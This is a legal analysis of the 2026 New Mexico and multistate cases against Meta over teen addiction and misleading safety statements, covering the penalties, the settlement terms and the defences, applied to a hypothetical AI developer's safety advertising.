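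### What Meta's staff found and what its executives said

A coalition of states sued Meta in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in October 2023, and 29 of them were plaintiffs when the case went to trial in 2026. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on June 29, discusses four of the public statements the states challenged. The table sets these statements beside internal evidence from her order and from the *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), which the New Mexico First Judicial District Court issued in a separate case.

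| Public statement | Internal evidence |
| --- | --- |
| 2018: The company told the BBC that "at no stage does wanting something to be addictive factor into" its design process | An internal report showed that by 2018 Meta knew autoplay, endless scroll and some notifications were "addictive-like" |
| 2021: Adam Mosseri, head of Instagram, told Congress, "I don't believe the research suggests that our products are addictive" | 2019: A company study of teenagers' well-being reported that "addiction is common on IG", especially among older girls |
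| 2021: Antigone Davis, head of safety, told Congress, "I disagree with calling our products addictive" | Davis wrote in an email about "issues we are seeing crop up, such as around addiction" |
| 2021: A senator asked Davis whether the business model was to keep people looking for longer. She said that was "not actually how we build our products" | 2020: A slide had arrows leading from fewer notifications to fewer sessions to less time spent |

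The BBC example is the weakest. The company was describing what its designers wanted, and designers can know that a feature is habit-forming without having intended it to be. Davis's email is more damaging because she wrote it herself, although "issues around addiction" could refer to complaints from the public. There is evidence that the research reached Mosseri. He was copied on a 2019 email that gave Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, statistics about problematic use. Another employee wrote that Mosseri "freaked out" when the employee brought up dopamine in a research review.

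Researchers call social media use *problematic* when people feel unable to control it and think it is harming their lives. Zuckerberg agreed under oath that Meta knew this was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users. In an August 2022 presentation, staff reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram each week showed behaviours associated with problematic use. In a 2023 survey, 56% of teenage Instagram users said they found it difficult to manage their time on social media. Those who said it interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram, so Meta also had a commercial reason to address the problem.

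Other internal findings concerned sexual exploitation. In June 2019, company researchers found that teenagers made up 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who had behaved inappropriately towards children. In an October 2020 chat, an employee wrote that a feature suggesting people users might know was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules.

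Gonzalez Rogers rejected Meta's request to end the case without a trial, because a jury could reasonably find Meta's denials of addiction untrue if the company had designed its platforms to make teenagers use them compulsively. She did not decide whether any of Meta's statements were deceptive. The states had offered evidence of more than a hundred statements, and neither side had given her a full list.

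### How the New Mexico jury reached $375 million

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta separately in December 2023. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), the state alleged that Meta had presented its platforms as safe for children despite repeated warnings from employees and outside experts. A jury heard the claims under the state's Unfair Practices Act from February 2 to March 24, 2026.

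The Act gave the state two grounds for holding Meta liable: knowingly misleading people, either through false statements or by leaving out material facts, and unconscionable conduct. The jury found Meta liable and then had to count the violations, because the Act allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each.

The text of a consumer law does not always make clear what counts as one violation. It could be each misleading statement, each person who saw one, or each person whose behaviour it changed. In Instruction 16, the judge told jurors to count people under 18 in New Mexico who had used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the alleged risks, or who would not have used it if they had known. The jury settled on 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty:

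75,000 × $5,000 = $375,000,000.

The maximum penalty depended on what the jury counted. A hundred misleading statements, counted individually, would have cost Meta at most $500,000. Instagram had an average of 180,116 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico between 2018 and 2024, and counting each of them would have raised the maximum to about $901 million. The jury's number is about 42% of that monthly average. It is a smaller share of all the teenagers who used Instagram over those years, since some left the platform and others joined. The round number suggests that the jurors made an estimate. They had little choice, because nobody could have questioned every teenager in the state.

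A teenager counted toward the jury's total if proper information would have kept them off Instagram, even if they enjoyed it and came to no harm. The state therefore avoided the problem of proof that defeated many patients' claims against Purdue, but it still had to persuade the jury that better information would have changed what many teenagers did.

The same penalty calculation could apply to an AI developer. Suppose 2,000 New Mexico teenagers would not have used the chatbot in the earlier example if they had known about its 82% result. At $5,000 per teenager, the maximum penalty would be $10 million, regardless of how often the company ran its "99%" slogan.

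A Los Angeles jury also found against Meta in March 2026, but in a negligence case brought by an individual user. A plaintiff in such a case has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure was a cause of the plaintiff's own injury. Internal research can help prove that the company knew of a danger, but the plaintiff does not have to show that the company made a misleading public statement. The verdict is therefore little help in judging when a safety statement breaks consumer protection law.

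### The dispute over causation

Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the rest of New Mexico's case without a jury in May 2026. The state argued that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, and he agreed in a ruling on August 6. He held that in New Mexico a nuisance need not involve land. He relied partly on the California lead paint decision. Oklahoma's highest court, by contrast, had refused to apply nuisance law to the sale of opioids.

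Meta had compared itself to a polluting factory, arguing that a court may order a factory to stop its emissions but not to close. Biedscheid used the comparison against the company. In his version, the platforms were the factory, the pollution was psychological harm to children and their sexual exploitation, and these harms had spread to schools, hospitals and the police. He also treated the 75,000 violations the jury found as evidence that Meta had behaved unreasonably.

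The state could not rely on the jury's count to prove that Meta caused this harm. Its main statistical evidence came from Zachary Ward, a health scientist who analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico students and adjusted for other possible causes recorded in the survey. He estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern they would not have had without social media. He also put the *attributable fraction*, the share of existing cases that would disappear without social media, at 21%.

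Ward's estimates imply that about 100 in every 1,000 children would have a concern only because of social media. If those 100 are 21% of all the children with a concern, about 480 of the 1,000 have one. Ward was therefore using a broad measure that covered nearly half the age group.

The calculation also assumes that the remaining link between social media and poor mental health is causal. Part of that link could exist because unhappy teenagers spend more time online. Jean Twenge, another of the state's experts, responded to this objection by citing studies that follow the same teenagers over time. She said most of them show that social media use leads to depression. She also cited experiments in which people who cut back on social media became less lonely and less depressed.

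Meta called several experts, including Laurence Steinberg and Randy Auerbach, who testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media harms mental health. Another Meta witness, Justin McCrary, criticised Ward's analysis. Meta also pointed to other causes of poor mental health in New Mexico, including poverty and abuse.

Biedscheid thought that Meta's experts had defined the relevant evidence too narrowly and that McCrary's presentation of the data was incomplete. He accepted that New Mexico's teenagers faced many other problems, but under state law a cause only has to be a significant link in bringing about the harm. He and the experts were partly answering different questions, because a judge in a civil case has to decide what is more likely than not, even when a scientist could reasonably say that the studies are not conclusive.

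The ruling is weaker where it moves from social media in general to Meta in particular. Ward's percentages covered every platform. In a 2024 Pew Research survey that Biedscheid cited, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube daily and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook. Biedscheid relied on educators who said that Instagram caused more trouble in their schools than other platforms did, and on Twenge's opinion that Meta's platforms were a substantial factor. He reduced the amount Meta had to pay because other companies shared the blame.

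### What Meta must pay and disclose in New Mexico

Biedscheid ordered Meta to put $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm, on top of the $375 million penalty, making $942 million in all.

| Purpose | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Treatment | $420 million |
| Screening and assessment | $90 million |
| Awareness and prevention | $33 million |
| Referral and coordination | $15 million |
| Running and evaluating the program | $9 million |

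The state's expert had proposed a 15-year plan. Biedscheid cut it to five years because a longer plan would have covered treatment for harm that did not yet exist, and he refused to make Meta pay for entire new clinics.

He also ordered Meta to tell users more about the risks. The company already published reports on how it enforced its rules, but he found them too hard to find and inadequate as a warning. For five years, Meta must:

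- show New Mexico users a banner linking to safety information, at least once a week for those under 18 and once a month for adults
- show new users under 18 a screen about safe use every day for their first 30 days
- pay for a public education campaign about the risks, the safety tools and how to report problems

The banner, screens and campaign all need the state's approval, and the state can edit the banner and screens. Biedscheid said he wanted a straightforward account of the risks, without frightening warnings or glossy advertisements for Meta's products.

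The order relies heavily on disclosure because Biedscheid thought he could do little about some of the most harmful features. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. He held that it did not block the state's claim, which concerned Meta's own design choices. But he thought ordering changes to autoplay, endless scroll or the recommendation algorithm would alter how users see other people's posts, which could violate Section 230 or the First Amendment. It would also put Meta at a disadvantage to competitors that were not part of the case. He therefore left those features alone and ordered Meta to educate people about them.

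He was willing to restrict features less closely tied to content. Meta must hide "like" counts from teenagers by default and stop most notifications to them at night and during school hours. It must also limit their combined use of Facebook and Instagram to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day.

The order also requires Meta to prevent its AI chatbots from having romantic or sexualised conversations with users under 18 in New Mexico, and to stop adults from using the chatbots to simulate such interactions with minors. Biedscheid noted that Meta had argued at length that teenagers often get around its safety tools, but had expressed "exasperated surprise" that people did not use its chatbots as instructed. He held that a company should expect users to misuse a chatbot, sometimes in ways that hurt themselves or others. A developer whose internal tests showed how people misuse its model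 would find it even harder to claim surprise.

If Meta appeals and posts a bond, the five-year period pauses until the appeal ends. An appeal could delay the money and the disclosures for a long time.

### The multistate trial and the $17 billion settlement

The federal case went to trial in Oakland, California, on August 18, 2026, and lawyers from California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey presented it for the states. The states set out two main consumer protection theories in the California Attorney General's Office's *Ahead of Opening Statements, Attorney General Bonta Lays Out Case Against Meta* (2026). They alleged that Meta had designed features it knew would drive excessive and harmful use by young people, and that it had lied to families and the public about the danger. They also accused Meta of collecting data from children under 13 without the parental consent that a federal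 privacy law requires.

Because of Section 230, Gonzalez Rogers had already limited the unfairness claims to three kinds of feature: filters that change a user's appearance, tools for restricting time on the platform, and Instagram's option to hold several accounts. She allowed the deception claims to cover a much wider range of conduct because they concerned Meta's own statements.

The jury heard only about a week of evidence. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that internal studies showed young users having harmful experiences at much higher rates than the company acknowledged publicly (Ruwitch, 2026, *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement*). The two sets of figures don't plainly contradict each other, because Meta's public reports counted content that broke its rules, and a teenager can have a bad experience with a post that breaks none of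 them. Like the developer who tests single messages and long conversations, Meta could have two accurate numbers and still mislead people by publishing only the lower one.

On August 25, the states questioned Mosseri about "Take a Break", an Instagram feature that nudges teenagers to close the app. They accused him of promoting it publicly when very few teenagers used it. Promoting a feature this way can mislead parents even if it works as described, because a parent who hears about a safeguard will probably assume that it protects many children. An AI developer that advertises parental controls could mislead parents in the same way if its own data show that hardly any of them turn the controls on.

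The state attorneys general and Meta announced a settlement the next day. They told the court in their *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) that they had been negotiating for more than two years. Meta disputed the claims and said it had acted reasonably and lawfully at all times. Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement within hours, according to WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*. At the hearing, she raised concerns about how Meta was handling attorney-client privilege, Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported. To approve such a deal, a judge must find it fair, reasonable and lawful, but does not have to decide who was right. The jury never ruled on whether Meta's statements were deceptive.

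Meta will pay up to about $17 billion over ten years, of which California expects between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion, according to the California Attorney General's Office. Although 29 states were in the lawsuit, the agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026). State attorneys general called it the largest state consumer protection settlement outside the tobacco agreements of the 1990s, Fortune (2026) reported.

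New Mexico, with about 2.1 million people, still won far more per resident than California, with about 39 million. It won roughly $450 per resident, while California will get between $38 and $54. But California has an approved agreement, and an appeals court could still reduce or overturn New Mexico's judgment.

Meta also agreed to changes that Biedscheid had refused to impose. A company can agree to terms that a court might lack the power to order. Biedscheid had rejected New Mexico's request for a child safety monitor because the state had not clearly defined what the monitor would measure, and he had not ordered changes to the recommendation algorithm. Under the federal settlement, an independent auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years, and young users will be able to choose a feed that does not use an algorithm to target them.

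Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Meta will stop offering them filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.

The settlement also bans Meta from making "further false, misleading, or deceptive statements around its safety features". State consumer law already forbids such statements, but Meta could now also be punished for disobeying a court order. The auditor may make the ban easier to enforce, because it has "expansive access to information and resources" and the right to speak to the attorneys general directly. If Meta promoted another little-used safety feature, the states might learn the real usage figures without suing first.

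Meta will also set up an independent foundation for social media research and give it data from users who consent, according to a company statement quoted by IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. Outside researchers could then study some of the questions on which the experts in New Mexico disagreed. The data may not settle those questions, because teenagers who agree to share their data may differ from those who refuse, and compulsive users could easily be in either group.

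## Defences: opinion, puffery, free speech and disclosure elsewhere

Before the states' case went to trial, Meta asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California for summary judgment on their deception claims, which would have ended those claims without a trial. A judge can grant summary judgment only if the two sides have no genuine dispute about a fact that matters, and she must read the evidence in the way most favourable to the side opposing the request. The court rejected all seven of Meta's reasons on June 29, 2026.

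The ruling meant only that a jury could find for the states. Their deception claims could proceed if even one statement warranted a trial. Meta settled in August, so the jury never judged the company's defences. An AI developer accused of misleading the public would probably raise most of the same defences.

### Disputed science, honest speakers and missing surveys

Meta argued that its denials of addiction could not be false because social media addiction is not an established condition. It is not listed in either standard diagnostic manual, the American DSM-5 or the international ICD-11. Gonzalez Rogers replied that the DSM-5 dates from 2013 and that the American Psychiatric Association has since defined the term. More importantly, Meta's executives had not been talking about a diagnosis. A jury could reasonably take "not addictive" to mean that Meta did not design its platforms to make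 teenagers use them compulsively. The states had two expert witnesses and Meta's own documents as evidence that it did design them that way.

The ruling makes it risky to defend an everyday word with a technical definition. A developer that advertises its chatbot as "safe" can't count on winning before trial by pointing out that researchers have no agreed definition of safety. It might still win at trial, as the opioid manufacturers did in California, because the state has to prove that the claim was false or misleading.

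Meta also argued that its speakers had not knowingly made false statements. By its count, thirteen states require some form of knowledge. It said nobody could knowingly misstate the answer to an unsettled question, and that what some employees believed did not show what Zuckerberg, Mosseri or Davis believed. Gonzalez Rogers did not need to combine different people's knowledge, because the states had evidence about each of the three, such as Davis's email about addiction.

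Meta next argued that the states had no consumer surveys showing that anyone would be misled. It relied on a case about dog food, in which a buyer claimed that "biologically appropriate" implied the food was free of BPA, an industrial chemical. Few people would read those words that way, so the buyer needed evidence. Gonzalez Rogers thought the meaning of "I disagree with calling our products addictive" was obvious, so the statement was misleading on its face if the products were designed to be addictive.

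The slogan in the chatbot example, "safe 99% of the time", is less clear. It makes a claim about safety, but a state might need a survey to show that parents take it to mean 99% of conversations rather than 99% of replies.

### Testimony and earnings calls

Some of the statements came from testimony to Congress and evidence to a British coroner's court. Meta said these statements were protected by the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, which shields people from liability for petitioning the government. It argued that the congressional hearings were meant to shape legislation. The states replied that Meta had not identified any bill that its witnesses were trying to influence.

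Gonzalez Rogers did not have to settle that argument, because the states had evidence that Meta deliberately spread its testimony to the public afterwards. Internal documents discussed changing parents' opinions through "policy elites", and Meta expected news of its statements to the coroner to reach a wide audience. She held that a company cannot immunise a public message by also delivering it to Congress.

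A developer could therefore lose this protection if its marketing team posts clips of the chief executive's testimony. If the company does not republish the testimony, the defence is stronger, as it was for the tobacco companies before Judge Kessler.

Meta also argued that 95 of the statements had nothing to do with commerce, because it had made them in places such as earnings calls, technology conferences and its own website. Many state laws cover only statements made in business or trade, or in connection with a consumer transaction. But Meta could not identify the 95 statements when Gonzalez Rogers asked it to.

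Gonzalez Rogers had already held that Meta's main trade is giving people access to its platforms in exchange for their data, so it did not matter that users pay nothing. Earnings calls were a closer question because their audience is investors. Sheryl Sandberg, then a senior executive, had told investors that Meta had to keep people safe and was doing so, but Meta knew that the press reports such calls to the public. Meta could still argue at trial that particular statements were not directed at consumers. Gonzalez Rogers also refused the states' request for a ruling in their favour on this point.

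She left it to the jury to decide whether the statements mattered to consumers. Alter, one of the states' experts, had argued that people are especially likely to rely on a company's statements about health and safety when its product is too technical for them to judge. This is at least as true of a chatbot as of Instagram.

### Can a company take part in a scientific debate?

Meta claimed First Amendment protection for four opinions its executives expressed in 2021. Zuckerberg called Meta's reporting on harmful content a "model", said research showed that social apps can benefit mental health, and said that Meta's platforms help people stay connected. The fourth opinion was Mosseri's statement to Congress about the research on addiction.

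The First Amendment strongly protects opinions on public questions. It gives less protection to commercial speech, and none to misleading commercial speech. Meta argued that its executives were discussing a public question, the effect of social media on young people. Gonzalez Rogers thought it equally plausible that they were reassuring customers and improving the brand, which can be commercial speech even if nobody is proposing a sale. She left that dispute for trial.

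*Kasky v. Nike* is California's leading case on this boundary. In the 1990s, critics accused Nike of selling shoes made in abusive conditions in Asian factories. Nike defended itself in press releases and in letters to newspapers and universities. Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued under the state's consumer laws, alleging that Nike's statements were false. In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that the speech was commercial, because a business was making factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included its customers. The court did not decide whether Nike's claims were false. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it without a ruling, and the parties settled.

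The dissenting judges raised the serious objection that Nike's critics had full First Amendment protection, so they could make honest mistakes without much fear of a lawsuit, while Nike could be liable for an innocent error in its reply. A company in that position may decide to say nothing, even when it knows more about the subject than anyone else. AI developers run many of the tests on their own models. If a developer believes an outside group's test exaggerates a danger, the public benefits from hearing why, but will hear less if every disputed sentence can lead to a consumer fraud case.

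A federal appeals court gave companies some of this protection in *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013). ONY, which sold a lung treatment for premature babies, sued a competitor over a journal article reporting that fewer babies died after receiving the competitor's product. ONY complained that the article left out relevant data on how long the babies stayed in hospital. Other scientists could answer the article in print, and the court held that scientific conclusions are not false advertising if scientists genuinely disagree about the subject, the data are not fraudulent, and the article describes its data and methods accurately.

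That is a sensible place to draw the line for AI. Suppose the chatbot's developer publishes a paper arguing that its 82% result is too pessimistic because the simulated users behaved unlike real ones. If the paper reports the result and explains the method, readers can judge the argument, and the company should be allowed to be wrong. Readers can't judge the 99% figure from a school poster. The argument for protection also fails if the company does not believe what it says, as the tobacco companies found when they defended their statements about secondhand smoke.

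### Section 230 and a company's own words

Section 230, the best-known defence in social media cases, does little to protect a company's own safety statements. It covers only information that someone else provided, and one test courts use is whether the company could have met its legal duty without changing what users post. If Meta says its platforms are not addictive, it can meet its duty not to mislead people by dropping or correcting the statement, without changing any user's post.

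Ruling on Meta's earlier request to dismiss the case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) said the company did not try to use Section 230 against claims that it had made false statements. The court said the same reasoning covered falsehoods in Meta's public reports on harmful content.

A failure to warn is harder to classify, as two appeals court decisions show. In one, a modelling website had learned from an outside source that two men were using it to find women to rape, but it did not warn its users. The court let the lawsuit proceed because a warning would not have required the site to change any content. In the other, parents and users sued the maker of an anonymous messaging app for not warning teenagers about the risk of bullying. The court ruled for the company because it considered the complaint to be about the company's failure to moderate messages.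 Gonzalez Rogers let the states pursue Meta for failing to warn about addiction, but said she was sceptical.

State courts have often been less receptive to Section 230 defences than she was. In April 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts allowed the state to sue Meta for designing addictive features and for misleading users about them, according to *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Recognizes Section 230 Is No Bar* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that had filed a brief opposing Meta's position. Law professor Eric Goldman wrote in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* that the decision severely limits, and may eliminate, the statute in Massachusetts.

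Goldman has also criticised a Nevada ruling that let the state sue Snap, the owner of Snapchat, for misrepresenting its app's dangers. *Catching Up on Some Social Media Addiction Rulings* argues that the court oversimplified the state's claims and so avoided Snap's arguments that the claims depended on users' content. He has a point, because a state could relabel almost any complaint about harmful posts as a complaint about a company's failure to mention them. His argument is much weaker against a lawsuit over a specific false statement that the company chose to publish.

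The U.S. Supreme Court may decide the dispute over Section 230. In August 2026, Meta asked it to review a Nevada case (*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026) and the Massachusetts case (MLex, *Meta seeks US Supreme Court ruling on Section 230, addictive algorithms*, 2026). The same month, a federal appeals court dismissed Meta's appeal in the multistate case for lack of jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert, so that decision did not resolve the dispute.

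These cases are less promising for an AI developer than for Meta. A chatbot writes its own replies, so the developer would struggle to argue that someone else provided them, except perhaps when the chatbot repeats a web page. The developer's advertising is its own speech in any case.

### "We published it in the system card"

Another defence is that AI developers often publish their bad results themselves. Suppose the chatbot's developer puts the 82% figure on page 140 of a 200-page system card and the slogan "safe 99% of the time" on its home page. It can fairly say that it hid nothing. Journalists, researchers and competitors can find the number and publicise it.

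Having published the finding elsewhere would help a developer against a charge of concealment. In July 2026 a Nevada court found it reasonably likely that Meta had broken the state's deception law, partly by failing to disclose what it knew about the risks that encrypted messages pose to children, according to the Nevada Attorney General's *Attorney General Ford Announces Win in Case Against Meta* (2026). The court issued a preliminary injunction, which is not a final decision.

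Publishing the figure in the system card does not correct the slogan for people who never see it there. Suppose 100,000 parents see the slogan, 2,000 of them open the system card, and 200 of those reach the 82% figure on page 140. If a quarter of the other 99,800 think the slogan covers whole conversations, it has misled about 25,000 parents. These numbers are invented, but the developer could measure the real ones from its website traffic and a survey.

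The FTC's rule on fine print, which it applied against Litton, also applies online. The agency's 2013 guidance, *.com Disclosures*, told companies to put necessary qualifications close to the claim. It warned against putting information integral to a claim behind a link, particularly some health and safety information. A figure on page 140 of a separate document is harder to find than one in a footnote.

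The New Mexico First Judicial District Court considered a similar defence when it examined Meta's Community Standards Enforcement Reports, which estimate how much content on its platforms breaks its rules. Demonstrations during the trial showed that the reports were hard to find. Meta's home page had no direct link to the section of the website containing them. In the app, a user had to open a menu, choose "help" and then press a button for the community guidelines. Meta did not show users a link when they signed up.

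Meta could have shortened the three-tap path to the reports with a better link, but the reports also measured the wrong thing. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness for the state, testified that they assessed Meta's ability to detect problems instead of how common the problems were. A teenager who found the reports would not have learned how often users encountered material about suicide or eating disorders, or faced sexual exploitation. Judge Biedscheid concluded that the reports did not correct Meta's misrepresentations, and he treated the inadequate disclosure as a significant cause of the public nuisance.

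His ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, and he was thinking mainly of adolescents, who are unlikely to read a corporate report. The chatbot's system card also has an advantage over Meta's reports, because its 82% figure answers the question a parent would ask, but the developer still has a problem because it put that figure in a system card.

The developer has a better argument based on cases about food and shampoo labels. The Ninth Circuit held in *Williams v. Gerber* (2008) that shoppers do not have to check the ingredients in small print to discover that the front of a package is misleading. But in *McGinity v. Procter & Gamble* (2023), it held that if the front is ambiguous, a court can consider the explanation on the back. The developer could argue that "99% of the time" is ambiguous and that the system card explains it. But a parent would have to find a separate document and know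 which of its many tables to consult, while a shopper only has to turn over the bottle.

The system card helps the developer more when the buyer is an expert. A hospital's technology department may well read it before signing a contract, and the FTC judges a claim by how its intended audience would understand it. Publication also helps where the law requires proof of deliberate concealment, as New Jersey's does for omissions, and it makes it harder for the FTC to show the dishonesty it needs to win refunds. But the card's date also shows that the developer knew about the 82% result by then, so it cannot claim ignorance if the slogan was still running a month later.

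### How vague is vague enough?

Meta's remaining argument was that 62 of the statements were puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. Companies have often won with this defence when they had promised safety in general terms. In her 2024 ruling, Gonzalez Rogers cited a court that found nothing "specific and measurable" about the word "safely", and another that dismissed a claim over a cruise line's promise that passengers would be "safely and adequately served".

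Gonzalez Rogers still refused to dismiss the states' claims. Whether a statement is puffery is usually a question for the jury, and the answer can depend on context. In the Gerber case, the word "nutritious" might have been harmless alone, but it contributed to a misleading package. Gonzalez Rogers treated Meta's reassurances as parts of one alleged scheme to obscure the risks, and in 2026 she again declined to decide which of the 62 statements were puffery. She also noted that consumer law is less demanding for plaintiffs than securities fraud law, so a company cannot assume that words a court has excused in an investor suit are safe to use in advertising.

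Taken too far, this approach would let a plaintiff turn dozens of empty phrases into a fraud case. It works best when a vague phrase affects how people understand a specific one. "We care about your child" adds little by itself, but next to "safe 99% of the time" it encourages parents to think the company measured what matters to them.

The table ranks some typical statements by an AI developer from least to most exposed, assuming the company has an adverse finding like the 82% result.

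| Statement | Exposure | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Safety is at the heart of our work" | Low | Nobody can measure it |
| "We test rigorously" | Low to moderate | "Rigorously" is vague, but the sentence implies that the company ran serious tests |
| "Our safest model" | Moderate | Anyone with the results can compare it with the company's earlier models |
| "Research does not suggest that our chatbot harms teenagers" | Moderate to high | It is an opinion, but the speaker may have seen research that does |
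| "Safe 99% of the time" | High | It is specific, and it leaves out the contrary result |

The order could change with the facts. "We test rigorously" becomes much riskier if the company cancelled its long-conversation test to meet a launch date. Whether "our safest model" is defensible depends on which test counts. In Anthropic's published results, Opus 4.5 did very slightly worse than Sonnet 4.5 on single messages but much better in longer conversations, so calling it the safer of the two on this subject would be reasonable. If the longer tests had favoured Sonnet 4.5, the same claim would have been hard to defend.

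Where a stated failure rate falls in the ranking depends on whether the number is right and the test was sound. "In our tests, 18% of twenty-exchange conversations about self-harm contained an unsafe reply" is as specific as the slogan, so a developer that got the number wrong could not call it puffery. If both conditions are met, though, it is the safest sentence to print beside the 99% figure, because it gives parents the information the slogan left out.

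## Proving what a company knew, and whether liability discourages testing

To show that "safe 99% of the time" is a half-truth, a plaintiff needs the 82% result, which is in the developer's own files. Under some laws, the plaintiff must also show who knew about it. Because internal evaluations are so useful to plaintiffs, a company may wonder whether it would be safer not to run them.

### How internal results reach a court

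Like the FTC, state attorneys general can demand documents before they sue, though companies sometimes resist. Meta argued that the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, excused it from answering a subpoena about false vaccine claims in public posts. Two D.C. courts disagreed, according to the D.C. Attorney General's *New Details from OAG Investigation into Meta's Failure to Combat Misinformation Online*.

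Private plaintiffs generally have to sue before they can use *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. EPIC noted that the states' case against Meta relied heavily on internal research the states got through discovery.

The two sides in a lawsuit often disagree about how far back discovery should go. *Discovery Analysis Litigating Platform Design* (2025), from KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, describes a dispute in which plaintiffs argued that TikTok's developers had used parts of earlier platforms. The court allowed discovery back to January 2016, about a year before TikTok launched. An AI developer that builds each model on the last one might likewise have to hand over test results for models it no longer offers.

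Companies usually hand over documents in confidence, but they can become public once someone files them in court. In the multistate case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California required "compelling reasons" to seal evidence and rejected requests based only on the material being confidential or proprietary.

Whistleblowers can get documents out without a lawsuit. Frances Haugen's material led to eight disclosures to the SEC in 2021, which included 19 internal studies of teenagers' health, according to Harvard's Shorenstein Center.

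A whistleblower's legal protection depends largely on who receives the information. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids listed companies to punish employees who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. The Ninth Circuit held in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011) that the Act does not protect leaks to the press. The Dodd-Frank Act gives stronger protection, but only to people who report to the SEC. They can also receive 10% to 30% of the money collected in a successful case with sanctions above $1 million.

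The FTC Act has no comparable protection. A researcher who tells the FTC that an advertisement is deceptive usually has to rely on state law, such as California's ban on punishing employees who report suspected violations to a supervisor or a government agency. Federal trade secrets law also gives immunity to people who disclose secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation, but that immunity doesn't cover disclosing them to a journalist.

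### Whose knowledge counts

Courts generally *impute* employees' knowledge to their company, meaning they treat the company as knowing whatever its employees learn that matters to their jobs. If the chatbot developer's safety team knows about the 82% result, courts would generally treat the developer as knowing about it too. But that does not prove the executive who approved the slogan knew it was misleading.

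Meta relied on this distinction in the multistate case. It cited a 2014 decision by a federal court in Colorado, which held that a plaintiff cannot prove fraud just by comparing a statement with everything a corporation's employees knew. Judge Gonzalez Rogers did not decide whether that rule applies to consumer claims.

The 82% result would therefore have different effects under different laws, even if it never left one researcher's folder:

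| What the plaintiff must prove | Effect of the result |
| --- | --- |
| For an FTC order: no knowledge | Helps show that the slogan was misleading |
| Under California's False Advertising Law: the company knew or should have known | Probably enough, since reasonable care includes asking the safety team |
| For civil penalties in Colorado: the company acted knowingly or recklessly | Probably not enough without evidence that someone responsible for the slogan knew of the problem or ignored signs of it |

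A company may still be liable if it makes sure its executives never see the result. Courts often treat *wilful blindness* as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The company in that case had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying.

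In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), a former Meta researcher made a similar accusation to a Senate subcommittee. He alleged that Meta had outside contractors hold reports of harm to users so that it could claim not to know about them. If that is true, the arrangement could count as a deliberate step, but a plaintiff would still need evidence that someone at Meta believed the reports probably contained bad news.

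Failing to run a test is not wilful blindness by itself, because a developer may not have thought of testing long conversations. The case for wilful blindness is stronger if an engineer warns that safeguards probably fail after twenty exchanges and a manager cancels the test to keep the result out of the company's files.

### When one bad run is a finding

Suppose the developer improves its chatbot and truthfully advertises that 95% of long conversations contain no unsafe reply. It then updates the model. A researcher tests 20 long conversations and finds an unsafe reply in two of them, which is 10% instead of the expected 5%.

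If the update changed nothing, the chance of finding two or more unsafe conversations would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ − (20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹) ≈ 0.26.

A perfectly unchanged model would do this badly in about a quarter of such tests. The researcher has a reason to look again, but has not shown that the advertisement is wrong. A larger test or a much worse score would be different:

| Conversations tested | Unsafe | Observed rate | 95% range for the true rate |
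| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 2 | 10% | 3% to 30% |
| 400 | 40 | 10% | 7% to 13% |
| 20 | 6 | 30% | 15% to 52% |

The advertised 5% failure rate falls inside the range for two failures in 20, but outside the range for 40 in 400. It also falls outside the range for six in 20, so a developer can't dismiss every small test as noise. These ranges account only for chance, not for grading mistakes or simulated users who behave unlike real ones.

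If the developer ran the 20-conversation test on ten updates that changed nothing, the chance that at least one would show two or more failures is about 95%. It may therefore be right to repeat the test after a bad result. But the developer can't discard the bad result once a repeat comes back clean, because a model with a true failure rate of 10% would still get a perfect score about one time in eight. If the model and the test are the same, the developer should combine all the runs.

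Courts do not require a particular sample size. In a 2011 case about the cold remedy Zicam, the Supreme Court held that reports of harm can matter to investors without being statistically significant. Still, two failures in 20 would be much weaker evidence than what persuaded the D.C. Circuit in the tobacco case. But if the larger test is inexpensive and the developer refuses to run it while continuing to advertise the 95% figure, a plaintiff could start to argue recklessness.

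### Lawyers' advice about research

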